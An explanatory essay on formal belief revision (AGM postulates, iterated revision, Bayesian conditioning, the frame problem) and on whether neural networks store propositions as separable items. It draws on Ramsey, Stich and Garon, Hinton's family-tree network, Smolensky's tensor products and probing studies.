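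A *belief base* avoids the problem by storing only the sentences the system holds in their own right. It is usually finite, and a derived belief disappears when the sentences supporting it are removed. If the reader's base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", contraction by "she had a child" removes both. The conditional was never in the base, so it cannot restore them.

A base also shows differences that a belief set hides. Consider two systems that both apply the rule about places inside places:

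```
First base:    in(EiffelTower, Paris), in(Paris, France)
Second base:   in(EiffelTower, Paris), in(Paris, France), in(EiffelTower, France)
```

Suppose one system's base contains "the tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France", and a second system's base also contains "the tower is in France". Their belief sets are identical, because the third sentence follows from the other two. If both learn that the tower is not in Paris, the first system loses its reason to believe that the tower is in France, while the second still believes it. The second system is right to keep the belief if somebody confirmed the country independently, and wrong if the third sentence was only a stored conclusion. Revising a base correctly therefore depends on the programmer having kept stored conclusions separate from independently confirmed sentences. A truth maintenance system does this with justifications,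 which record what each belief was derived from.

Contradictions also do less damage in a base. There is only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence, so a system that reaches it cannot recover its earlier beliefs from it. An inconsistent base still contains only the sentences that were stored, and the system can remove one of them. It needs a ranking to choose which one, but Nebel's *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* shows how to use priorities over the stored sentences alone, without ranking everything that follows from them.

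### One revision after another

The postulates so far cover a single change. After it, the system has a new belief set but no instructions for a new entrenchment ordering, and it needs one before it can revise again. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that AGM therefore permits improper responses to a sequence of observations, and added four postulates:

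```
DP1   If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q
DP2   If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q
DP3   If K * q implies p, then (K * p) * q implies p
DP4   If K * q does not imply ¬p, then (K * p) * q does not imply ¬p
```

DP1 requires that learning that the tower is in Italy and then that it is in Rome has the same result as learning only that it is in Rome. DP2 requires that if the second sentence contradicts the first, the system ends up as though it had never learned the first. DP3 and DP4 prevent early evidence for a claim from counting against it later. If learning q alone would lead the system to believe p, or at least to leave p possible, then learning p first must not change that.

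DP2 is controversial. Suppose the system is told that the tower is in Rome and closed for repairs, and then that it is not in Rome. If the system had no earlier belief about repairs, DP2 makes it also drop the belief that the tower is closed. This is sensible if the first report was a hoax, but too drastic if a generally careful reporter made one mistake. DP2 treats both cases the same way because the sentences don't include their source.

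Even all four postulates leave a lot of freedom. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, compares ten methods. Each represents a state of belief as a ranking of possible situations, and the system believes whatever holds in the situations at the top. One of his examples concerns a beach restaurant, where the visitor expects sun and an open restaurant. Two of the methods rearrange her ranking as follows when she learns that the restaurant is closed:

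| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | sun, open | cloud, open | sun, closed | cloud, closed |
| Natural revision | sun, closed | sun, open | cloud, open | cloud, closed |
| Lexicographic revision | sun, closed | cloud, closed | sun, open | cloud, open |

*Natural* revision moves only the best "closed" situation to the top, while *lexicographic* revision moves every "closed" situation above every "open" one. Both leave the visitor expecting sun and a closed restaurant. But if she then sees clouds, the highest cloudy situation under natural revision is "cloud, open", so she loses what she learned about the restaurant and goes back to thinking that it is open. Under lexicographic revision, she still believes that it is closed.

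Both methods satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, although Darwiche and Pearl argued against natural revision. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, find these arguments convincing and add a condition that stops a system from completely ignoring the second-to-last sentence. Liberatore proves that lexicographic revision can reverse the order of two situations but can never make them equally believable if they started out unequal. *Full meet* revision can make them equal, but it cannot reverse a whole ranking.

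Another reasonable demand is that revision leave unrelated beliefs alone, so that news about the tower does not affect beliefs about Shakespeare. Rohit Parikh turned this into an axiom. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that this axiom is, in a strong sense, inconsistent with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. They conclude that the classical AGM approach still has no fully satisfactory account of repeated revision.

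### Revising degrees of belief

A system that stores credences can use *Bayesian conditioning* instead. When it learns s, its new credence in any proposition x is its old credence in both together, divided by its old credence in s:

```
new credence in x  =  old credence in (x and s) / old credence in s
```

For the tower, suppose the system's starting credences, called its *prior*, are those in the second column below. They leave out the possibility that both of its original beliefs are false.

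| Situation | Prior | After learning for certain that the tower is not in France | After one fallible report that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris, and Paris is in France | 0.989 | 0 | 0.645 |
| The tower is elsewhere in France | 0.005 | 0 | 0.003 |
| The tower is outside France, and Paris is in France | 0.005 | 0.833 | 0.293 |
| The tower is in Paris, and Paris is not in France | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.059 |

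Learning for certain that the tower is not in France eliminates the first two situations. The other two had a combined credence of 0.006, so credence in the third rises from 0.005 to 0.005/0.006, or 0.833. Credence that the tower is in Paris falls from 0.99 to 0.167, and credence that Paris is in France falls from 0.999 to 0.833. The system keeps some credence in both beliefs, but the larger drop is in the one that the entrenchment ordering rejected.

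The last column treats the news as a report that could be wrong, with a probability of 0.9 of appearing if the tower were outside France and 0.01 if it were inside. The system is certain that it received the report, so it conditions on having received it. Its credence that the tower is outside France rises from 0.006 to about 0.35, so it should still think that the tower is probably in Paris. A second, equally reliable and independent report would raise the figure to 0.98. Neither AGM nor its modified versions allow such gradual change. AGM's Success postulate requires the system to accept the first report outright, and the modified versions also let it reject the report or accept only part of it.

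The choice between the tower and Paris still depends on priors that come from outside the system. The third situation ended up five times as probable as the fourth because it started that way, and the evidence did not change that ratio. If the two priors had been reversed, the system would have concluded that Paris was probably not in France. Further evidence, such as a map, could correct a bad prior unless that prior was zero.

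Conditioning can never raise a probability of zero, because multiplying or dividing zero leaves it at zero. Conditioning on a sentence also makes that sentence certain, so a system that has conditioned on "the tower is not in France" cannot later condition on "the tower is in France". AGM allows that reversal.

If a system combined the two approaches by counting any proposition with a credence above, say, 0.95 as an outright belief, its beliefs might not form a belief set. "The tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France" could each have a credence of 0.96 while their conjunction had only 0.94, so the system would believe each sentence but not their conjunction. Hannes Leitgeb's more complicated criterion avoids this, but can count a proposition with a credence of 0.51 as a full belief. Sven Ove Hansson's approach counts a proposition as fully believed if its probability is 1 or falls short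 of 1 by an infinitely small amount. For consistent inputs, this yields exactly the AGM revisions, so the two theories can describe the same change at different levels of detail.

### What revision costs

Even with an ordering or a prior, a system must check whether a new sentence contradicts what it already believes before adding it. For n independent yes-or-no sentences, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, or more than a billion for 30 sentences. Good programs usually avoid trying them all, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For languages that can also express statements about all objects and the relations between them, no program can settle every question of consistency.

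Revision can be harder still. According to *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009), Eiter and Gottlob showed in 1992 that deciding what follows after a revision is "Π₂ᵖ-complete" for classical propositional approaches. A computer that could answer any consistency question instantly might still need to answer exponentially many of them. But *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that a polynomial number of such questions is enough for sequences of several common kinds of revision, including natural and lexicographic ones, though each question can still be hard. These are worst-case results, and revising a small or well-organised knowledge base may not be difficult.

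Systems that use probabilities face a similar problem of scale. A complete table of credences for 30 yes-or-no propositions also has more than a billion entries. *Bayesian networks* shrink the table by recording which propositions depend directly on which, and some, such as those shaped like a tree, allow quick exact answers. But in general, computing an exact probability in a Bayesian network is at least as hard as the consistency problem, so large systems often use approximations.

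### When the world changes

AGM revision and Bayesian conditioning, as described so far, treat new information as being about a world that has not changed. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine, but not if she hears that somebody has since put a book there. Researchers call changing beliefs to reflect a change in the world *updating*. "The tower is in Rome" could call for either revision or updating. If the guidebook was always wrong, the tower was never in Paris, but if engineers moved it last week, it was there until then. Attaching a time to each sentence lets a system record the difference.

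A system that reasons about events must work out what they leave unchanged. Suppose it has a rule that moving an object to a city puts the object in that city. If the Eiffel Tower is moved, ordinary logic doesn't let the system conclude from this rule that the tower is still made of iron or that the Louvre is still in Paris, because the rule mentions neither. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this as the *frame problem* in 1969. Writing a separate rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged could take 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

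STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, dealt with the problem by listing only what each action changes and leaving the rest of the knowledge base as it was. In that style, moving the tower looks like this:

```
action:   move(EiffelTower, Paris, Rome)
delete:   in(EiffelTower, Paris)
add:      in(EiffelTower, Rome)
```

When an action moves the Eiffel Tower to another country, the system needs no further rule to keep the Louvre in Paris. But if the knowledge base contains in(EiffelTower, France), the system keeps that too, although it is now false. Working out an action's indirect effects is called the *ramification problem*. The tower's country changes with its city, and its restaurants move with it. A programmer could list these effects under the action, but the list would depend on what was inside the tower that day.

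Alternatively, the program can derive the indirect effects from general rules. Given the rule that nothing can be in two countries at once, the program has to give up either "the tower is in France" or "Rome is in Italy", and a default that things stay as they are supports both equally. The program also needs a rule that moving an object can change which country the object is in, but not which country a city is in. Somebody has to write that rule, just as somebody has to supply the entrenchment ordering or the prior.

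## The argument that explicit propositions make epistemic status easier to classify

A truth maintenance system can withdraw "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" by changing the label on one node. Supporters of symbolic systems argue that this works because each proposition has a sentence of its own, and that a neural network has nothing comparable to label. In steps, the argument is:

1. An epistemic status, such as "reported" or "withdrawn", has to attach to some item.
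2. A symbolic system has one addressable item for each proposition, namely the stored sentence.
3. A neural network spreads what it has learned about many propositions over the same weights.
4. So people can assign, inspect and change a claim's status more easily in a symbolic system.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else in or around a network could serve as the item, and most of the philosophical replies dispute that.

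Lenat and Marcus come closest to stating the whole argument. They want a trustworthy system to answer repeated "why?" questions until it reaches basic facts, to give a source for each one, and to state wild guesses less confidently than well-supported conclusions. They say that language models cannot soundly explain their conclusions in this way, whereas "provenance and explicit justification are the superpower of machine reasoning". In one of their examples, a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer, and it cited a nonexistent article, naming a real journal and people who had published there. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold each other to the standard they propose.

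The idea predates language models. Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, traces it to John McCarthy's early proposal to write what a system needs to know in a formal language. Outsiders could then examine that knowledge and improve the system's behaviour by telling it things. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published by Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba gives a blunt version of step 3. He argues that once a network has broken its inputs into small features, the original components are lost, and nobody can explain the output in terms of them. Saba also predicts that such networks will never plan or reason well. Later models have made that prediction hard to defend, but his point about lost components does not depend on it.

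### Finding, labelling, tracing and changing

"Easier to classify" combines four claims about a belief such as "the tower is in Paris":

- People can *find* it, by pointing to the part of the system that holds it.
- They can *label* it with a status.
- They can *trace* its support, by listing what the system based it on.
- They can *change* it alone, leaving unrelated beliefs as they were.

A system can let people find and label a proposition without letting them trace its support. This happens, for example, when a knowledge base stores "the tower is in France" without a justification.

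People can also label a network's claims without locating them inside the network. For example, they can ask a language model questions and mark some of its answers "disputed" in a spreadsheet, but this doesn't change how the model answers. In Doyle's truth maintenance system, by contrast, the program's other conclusions depend on whether a node is labeled IN or OUT. A label is useful for revising beliefs only if it affects what the system does next, and step 1 leaves out this requirement.

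Some theories of knowledge make tracing less important. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, asks what justification could mean for a network whose grounds are spread over representations that are hard to put into words. One option he describes is to treat the network as a belief-producing process and ask how reliable it is in a setting where people test and correct it. If a network answered 98% of questions about the locations of buildings correctly, that record would support its answer about the tower, but it would not show whether the network had learned the answer from a guidebook or a novel.

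### A network with sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, make the most detailed case that a network has no separate item for each proposition. They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then beliefs do not exist, a position called *eliminativism*. They do not claim that memory does work this way, and they note that a reader who finds eliminativism absurd could treat the argument as a reason to reject such networks as models of the mind. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls theirs the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism.

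Ramsey and colleagues begin with what everyday explanations of behaviour assume about beliefs. They call these assumptions *propositional modularity*:

- Beliefs are *functionally discrete*, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs are *semantically interpretable*, which means that each has a content that helps to predict what a person will think or do. People who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learn that there is snow, will typically expect a delay.
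- Beliefs are *causally active*, and one can be at work while another is idle. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and that the train he claims to have taken is out of service. If Clouseau infers that the butler is lying, he may have relied on the hotel, the train or both, and everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which.

Older models of memory fit these assumptions. In a *semantic network*, each proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts in it. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and can check whether a particular search reached a given node.

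To show the contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network that judged sixteen propositions about animals as true or false. They gave it each proposition as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property:

```
Dogs have fur       11000011 00001111   true
Dogs have paws      11000011 00110011   true
Fish have scales    11110000 00110000   true
Cats have gills     11001100 00000011   false
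```

Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit fed every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 weights. Each hidden or output unit also had a *bias*, a constant added to its weighted input, so training adjusted 73 numbers. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation until the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The trained network also correctly classified two new propositions, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

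They found no part of Network A that stood for "dogs have fur" alone. Every answer passes through the same four hidden units, and each weight helps to store information about several propositions. An input of 0 contributes nothing whatever its weight is, and eight of the digits for "dogs have fur" are 0, so half the weights in the first layer do not affect that answer. Those weights still help with answers about cats or fish, so they do not belong to a single proposition either.

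Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one new node. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer. They also argued that the many possible networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and weights.

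The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would also have different weights throughout. Unless A and B started with identical weights, some of the difference between them comes from their starting weights, not from the proposition about fish eggs.

Shared weights also don't rule out changing one answer alone. Sixteen answers put only sixteen requirements on 73 adjustable numbers, so some combination of small changes may well shift one answer and leave the other fifteen almost unchanged. That combination might be hard to find in a large network, and it would not show where "dogs have fur" is, but it would show that changing a belief does not require locating it.

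### Where a network might keep its beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that networks may have a hidden code that keeps propositions separate. By analogy, a word processor may scatter parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, making it hard to locate, yet someone who knew enough about the program could erase that sentence and no other. They concede that they cannot rule out such a code in networks, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They reply that critics have to show that it is likely, not merely possible.

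Another suggestion is that the item is the pattern of hidden-unit activations. For "dogs have fur", the four hidden units in Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Every proposition has its own set of four values, which could serve as its code. Ramsey and colleagues object that this leaves out standing beliefs, because Network A has the pattern for a proposition only while processing that proposition, and can have only one pattern at a time.

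A transformer computes a separate hidden state for each token at each layer, so it could represent many propositions at once. But these states are temporary. Labelling one would classify what the model is representing during a conversation, and the label would not carry over to the next conversation unless something stored it.

A third proposal identifies a lasting belief with the network's *disposition* to produce a particular pattern in response to a particular input. A disposition lasts even when nothing triggers it, as sugar remains soluble while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept this, but reply that the dispositions are not separate enough. The same weights produce them all, so there is no obvious way to say that Clouseau's belief about the train contributed to his inference and his belief about the hotel did not. This objection concerns tracing which beliefs contributed to an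 inference. Someone who only wanted to record that the network accepts "dogs have fur" could give it the input and read the output.

Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), dispute the assumption behind that reply. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offer a concrete model as a counterexample. One rejoinder is that the parts of their model that act separately are not truly distributed, so the model is not the kind of network the argument was about.

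McClelland and colleagues' network for roses and steaks illustrates how shared connections might still act separately. Its weights are the sum of a set for the rose and a set for the steak, so the output for the rose is:

```
(rose weights + steak weights) × sight of rose
    =  rose weights × sight of rose  +  steak weights × sight of rose
    =  smell of rose                 +  0
```

The last term is zero because the two visual patterns are uncorrelated. What the network stored about steaks therefore makes no difference to its answer about roses, even though every connection is shared. In Network A, "dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" share their first eight digits, so their effects would not cancel completely. Someone who had only the summed weights, without the visual patterns, could not tell which two sets of weights had been added.

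Beliefs might also be visible only at a higher level of description. The connectionist Paul Smolensky partly supports step 3, since he holds that a network's misrepresentation of the world cannot always be traced to a particular state or component. But he also compares connectionist models to quantum mechanics and older cognitive models to classical mechanics. Quantum mechanics did not show that planets or billiard balls do not exist, so talk of separate beliefs could similarly be a useful approximation. Ramsey and colleagues think a better comparison is the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, because scientists abandoned both the theory and the fluid. The philosopher Andy Clark responded to their argument with what he called "dog-legged realism". Stich called the proposal clever, but considered his disagreement with Clark "relatively fussy and technical" beside larger questions about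 eliminativism.

Finding structure at a higher level requires a method that can fail when the structure is absent. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on how language models represent grammar, warns that an overly expressive tool for interpreting a network can find structure that is not there. The same risk applies to beliefs, because a tool flexible enough to match any sentence to some combination of weights would find a belief in a random network.

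### Belief without a separate inner item

On *interpretationist* views, believing something does not require a separate inner item. Donald Davidson's imagined interpreter works out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett treats people as having whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of what they do. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person, but still looked for beliefs that fit the whole system. Chalmers notes that approaches restricted to behaviour have gradually lost favour, but he agrees that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture is not built around them.

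If this is right, Network A as a whole could believe that dogs have fur even if no part of it is that belief. We could then assign an epistemic status to the pair of network and proposition. Chalmers proposes a *thought log* that would work this way. This separate system would take in the facts about a network's computation and list the network's attitudes in explicit sentences, even if the network itself contained no explicit sentences. For example, the log might list a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain chess move will win.

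A thought log would make a network's beliefs easier to label, but it would not show why the network held them. Chalmers therefore adds *reason logging*, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. He expects the research to take decades. Even a perfect log would only describe the network, so deleting a line from it would not change the network.

Some AI systems, called *language agents*, use a language model to decide what to do and store their memories and plans as sentences in ordinary language. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief, including ones that require sentence-like representations, allow these agents to have beliefs, and that their "language of thought" is English. The argument does not extend easily to a language model on its own, because the agent's sentences are stored outside the model's weights. The argument still suggests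 that a system can contain a neural network and also have separate sentences that can be labeled by epistemic status.

### How much an explicit system leaves unlabelled

Step 2 is accurate only for the sentences that a symbolic system stores, not for the consequences that follow from them. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could derive tens of billions of new conclusions in one step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions within a few more. Cyc can answer how many thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had, although nobody entered that fact. Almost all of such a system's commitments therefore have no explicit sentence to label until a query produces one.

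Beliefs that a system infers but does not store are also harder to change one at a time. Cyc's builders wanted it to treat moose and mice as separate kinds of animal. Covering the 10,000 most common types of living thing this way would have taken about a hundred million statements, so they instead connected Cyc to the biological classification of species and added a single rule that two groups are separate unless one belongs to the other. If one of the resulting conclusions is wrong, there is no stored statement to delete, so someone has to write an exception.

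When a program derives a sentence, it must work out the sentence's epistemic status from the premises. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and warn that long chains can go wrong when each step is only usually true. If each of a hundred steps were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, the chance that all of them held would be about 37%. The conclusion could therefore be poorly supported even if every premise had an accurate label and a known source.

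Many claims are also vague. "The tower is in central Paris" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, because people disagree about where the centre ends. Belle replies to critics who think that logic can handle only yes-or-no claims. *Fuzzy logic*, which is about sixty years old, gives a sentence a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A common rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two values, so if A is 0.6 and B is 0.4, "A and B" is 0.4.

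Other logics let a programmer state probabilities inside the formal language. For example, a knowledge base could state that Paris is certainly in France, that the tower is more likely to be open than its lifts are to be running, and that the probability of the lifts running is at most 0.6. Symbolic systems can therefore represent uncertainty explicitly, even when nobody knows the exact probability.

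However, someone still has to decide what a number means. Suppose that "the tower is in central Paris" has a value of 0.6 and its negation 0.4. If these are degrees of truth, the fuzzy rule gives 0.4 to the claim that the tower both is and is not in central Paris, which may reasonably describe a borderline case. If they are credences, that claim must have a value of 0. The number is explicit in both cases, but a program that applied the wrong rule would draw the wrong conclusions.

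### Evidence about many beliefs at once

Suppose a visitor follows a map to the tower's supposed address in Paris and finds no tower. She could conclude that the tower is not in Paris, that the map is wrong, that she misread it, or that she is in a different city. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that we test our beliefs against evidence as a group, a view known as *holism*, and that a person could keep any one belief if she were willing to change enough of the others.

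Holism makes it harder to give each sentence its own status. The failed visit counts against a set of beliefs, so marking only "the tower is in Paris" as disputed would misrepresent the evidence. De Kleer's system can record the conflict accurately as a nogood, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, without specifying which are false.

Separate credences can also leave out how beliefs are connected. Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two claims in a newspaper. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.25. If both came from one informant who is either right about everything or wrong about everything, that chance is 0.5. The individual credences are the same in both cases, so the system also needs to store the connection. Bayesian networks can do this, but the epistemic status then belongs to a whole structure of propositions.

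Holism concerns which beliefs the evidence connects, and the shared weights in a neural network may connect different ones. A weight change that corrected a model's answer about the tower's location might also alter its answers about steak, although nothing about the tower is evidence about steak. So the fact that changing one weight affects many answers does not show that a neural network suits holism better.

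### Ease and accuracy

Explicit sentences also take a lot of work to write. Cyc's builders looked for common sense by examining random pieces of text. They extracted facts such as "horses have heads" and "barns don't have heads" from the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", then tried to generalise each fact as far as possible. Labelling adds to this work, since deciding the status of twenty million assertions at one minute each would take about 167 years of full-time work.

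Automatic translation could reduce this work, but it can also produce explicit mistakes. Lenat and Marcus report that GPT-3, an early language model, translated into a formal language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked close to correct at first, but in it the date touched the object. A program could attach a source and a credence to that sentence as easily as to a correct one.

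The argument is therefore strongest when limited to stored sentences. People can find and label them directly, and can trace their support if the program kept justifications. An auditor could use one query to get a complete list of the sentences a symbolic system has marked "observed". But sentences that are easy to classify can still be classified wrongly. If she checked a hundred of the sentences on the list, she might find that thirty were hearsay.

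## How a neural network represents a proposition

Ramsey and colleagues trained their network on facts about animals and gave it a ready-made eight-digit code for each animal. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network that learned its own codes. It learned propositions about two families. Each proposition consisted of a person, a relationship and another person, as in "Colin has-aunt Jennifer".

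The input was a *local representation*, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, define as one unit for each thing. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton turned on the unit for Colin and the unit for has-aunt. Nothing in that input showed Colin's age or nationality, or that he was more like one person than another. The activations then passed through three layers of hidden units to the answer:

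```
24 people         →  6 units  ┐
                              ├→  12 units  →  6 units  →  24 people
12 relationships  →  6 units  ┘
```

The network had 576 connections. It learned about two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape and together contained 104 true propositions. Hinton trained it on 100 of these, with 1,500 passes through the set, and kept the other four as a test. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. The network answered all four test questions correctly in one run and three in the other, but four questions are a very small test. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported a method that generalised better on the family task than any published before it.

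The six units for the first person learned features that Hinton had not supplied. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. No unit encoded the first person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is female regardless of whose aunt she is).

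Colin's code is therefore a *distributed representation*, a pattern over several units, each of which is also part of the patterns for other people. Later layers can combine the features. For example, a unit might become active whenever the first person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, and then make old people more likely in the answer. Hinton called such a step a *micro-inference*. One such unit helps with many propositions, and it lets the network make sensible predictions about someone new. If the network learned that Jane was old, it would predict that her husband was old too.

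While the network is answering, it represents "Colin has-aunt Jennifer" as patterns in three groups of units, one for each role. No single unit stands for the whole proposition. Afterwards only the weights remain, and they store regularities from which the network can produce the answer again. Because of these regularities, the network also slightly activated a wrong answer in every test case, the person in the matching position in the other family.

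Jennifer also has two unrelated codes, one for when she is the person asked about and one for when she is the answer. Hinton acknowledged that a network needs some way to recognise that both codes represent the same person. In 1981 he had proposed a mechanism for translating between such codes, but he did not include it in this network.

### Who loves whom

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this *systematicity* central to their case against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). A symbolic system has it by construction, because both sentences use the same three symbols in a different order. A network with separate codes for John as the lover and John as the loved needs a further explanation of why the ability to represent one proposition should come with the ability to represent the other.

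Their underlying complaint is that a network's representations lack parts that correspond to the parts of a proposition. In a symbolic machine, the expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A", so one rule, "from 'P and Q', write 'P'", works on every expression of that form, however long. In a simple network for the same inference, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader, and swapping them wouldn't change how the network runs. Replacing each node with a pattern of activity over many units doesn't help, because part of a pattern need not represent part of the proposition.

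One might instead represent a proposition as a set of active features, with the roles built in. "The tower is in Paris" would be {tower-as-thing, in, Paris-as-place}. This works for one proposition at a time. But consider two pairs:

- The tower is in Paris, and the Colosseum is in Rome.
- The tower is in Rome, and the Colosseum is in Paris.

Both pairs of propositions give the set {tower-as-thing, Colosseum-as-thing, in, Paris-as-place, Rome-as-place}, which doesn't show which building is in which city. Adding more specific features, such as "tower-as-thing-in-Paris", would distinguish the pairs, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the network would then need roughly as many basic features as a language has sentences. Even with such features, it could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

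### Binding with tensor products

Paul Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) describes how a network can combine a thing with its role by multiplication. Each role in a structure has a pattern of activations, and so does each *filler*, the thing that occupies the role. To bind the two, the network multiplies every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. The resulting grid of products is their *tensor product*, written filler ⊗ role. The sum of the grids for all the bindings represents the whole structure.

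Here is a small example with two numbers in each pattern:

```
Fillers:   tower = (2, 1)      Paris = (1, 3)
Roles:     thing = (1, 1)      place = (1, −1)

tower ⊗ thing  =  | 2   2 |        Paris ⊗ place  =  | 1  −1 |
                  | 1   1 |                          | 3  −3 |

"The tower is in Paris"  =  | 3   1 |
                            | 4  −2 |
```

Reversing the roles, so that Paris is in the tower, gives a different grid:

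```
Paris ⊗ thing  +  tower ⊗ place  =  | 3  −1 |
                                    | 4   2 |
```

If the network had simply added the patterns for the tower and Paris, it would have got (3, 4) both times.

The network can also recover a filler, which is called *unbinding*. To find out which thing is in the place, it multiplies each row of the grid by the pattern for "thing", adds up each row, and divides by the sum of the squares of that pattern, which is 2:

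```
thing:   (3×1 + 1×1,     4×1 + (−2)×1)    / 2  =  (4, 2) / 2  =  (2, 1)  =  tower
place:   (3×1 + 1×(−1),  4×1 + (−2)×(−1)) / 2  =  (2, 6) / 2  =  (1, 3)  =  Paris
```

The answers are exact because the two role patterns are *orthogonal*, which means that multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives zero (1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0). Each binding therefore contributes nothing when the network unbinds the other. All four numbers in the grid depend on both the tower and Paris, yet the network can recover both without error, so sharing units does not by itself destroy the separate parts of a proposition.

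Adding two whole propositions again loses track of which filler goes with which. With the tower and the Colosseum, the sum is (tower + Colosseum) ⊗ thing + (Paris + Rome) ⊗ place, regardless of which building is in which city. Smolensky notes that no choice of patterns can avoid this kind of collision. However, his method allows a filler to serve as a role for another filler, and tower ⊗ Paris + Colosseum ⊗ Rome keeps the pairs separate. Each binding multiplies the sizes of the patterns, so binding two patterns of a thousand numbers each takes a million units, and binding the result to another such pattern takes a billion.

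Fodor and Pylyshyn had already conceded that a network could run a symbolic system, since one can build a Turing machine out of units. They would say that the symbols then explain the thinking and the network is only the hardware. Smolensky agreed that merely implementing a symbolic program was not enough, because the network might be faster and handle hardware faults better but would be just as brittle as the program. He wanted the network to work on the whole grid at once, satisfying many weak constraints in parallel, without unbinding the parts and applying rules to them one by one.

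I find it hard to call this a mere implementation, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition requires the symbols to be physical parts whose structure causes the behaviour.

No single part of the grid represents the tower. Tensor products show that a network can bind things to roles, but not whether ordinary training produces anything similar. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's own representations with an equation describing a symbolic structure, and the network's behaviour changed little. This suggests that ordinary training often does produce something similar.

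### Reading propositions from trained networks

Researchers look for propositions in a trained network with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a separate weight, adds up the results, and outputs "true" if the total is above a threshold. Chalmers describes several early experiments of this kind. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) used a network trained on text about a miniature world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest". They trained probes to detect from the network's activations whether propositions such as contains(chest, key) were true in that world, and the probes succeeded with activations from certain areas of the network.

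A probe can succeed because of a correlation that the network never uses. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether a network trained to play the board game Othello used the information their probes found. The probes could detect whether a given square, such as e4, held a black tile. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. So the pattern both reflected the state of the board and affected the network's moves.

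These two kinds of evidence correspond to two families of theories about what makes an internal state represent something. According to *information* theories, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. According to *use* theories, its content depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour. Chalmers notes that few people now expect either kind of theory to be complete on its own. The Othello experiment meets both criteria, whereas *causal tracing*, a method for locating facts in a network, relies almost wholly on use.

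What a state represents may also depend on things outside the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose oceans are filled with a clear liquid that looks like water but isn't H₂O. People there use the word "water" for that liquid, even if everything in their heads matches ours. Similarly, if a network's training texts had always used "the Eiffel Tower" for a replica in another city, the same weights might represent a proposition about the replica. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

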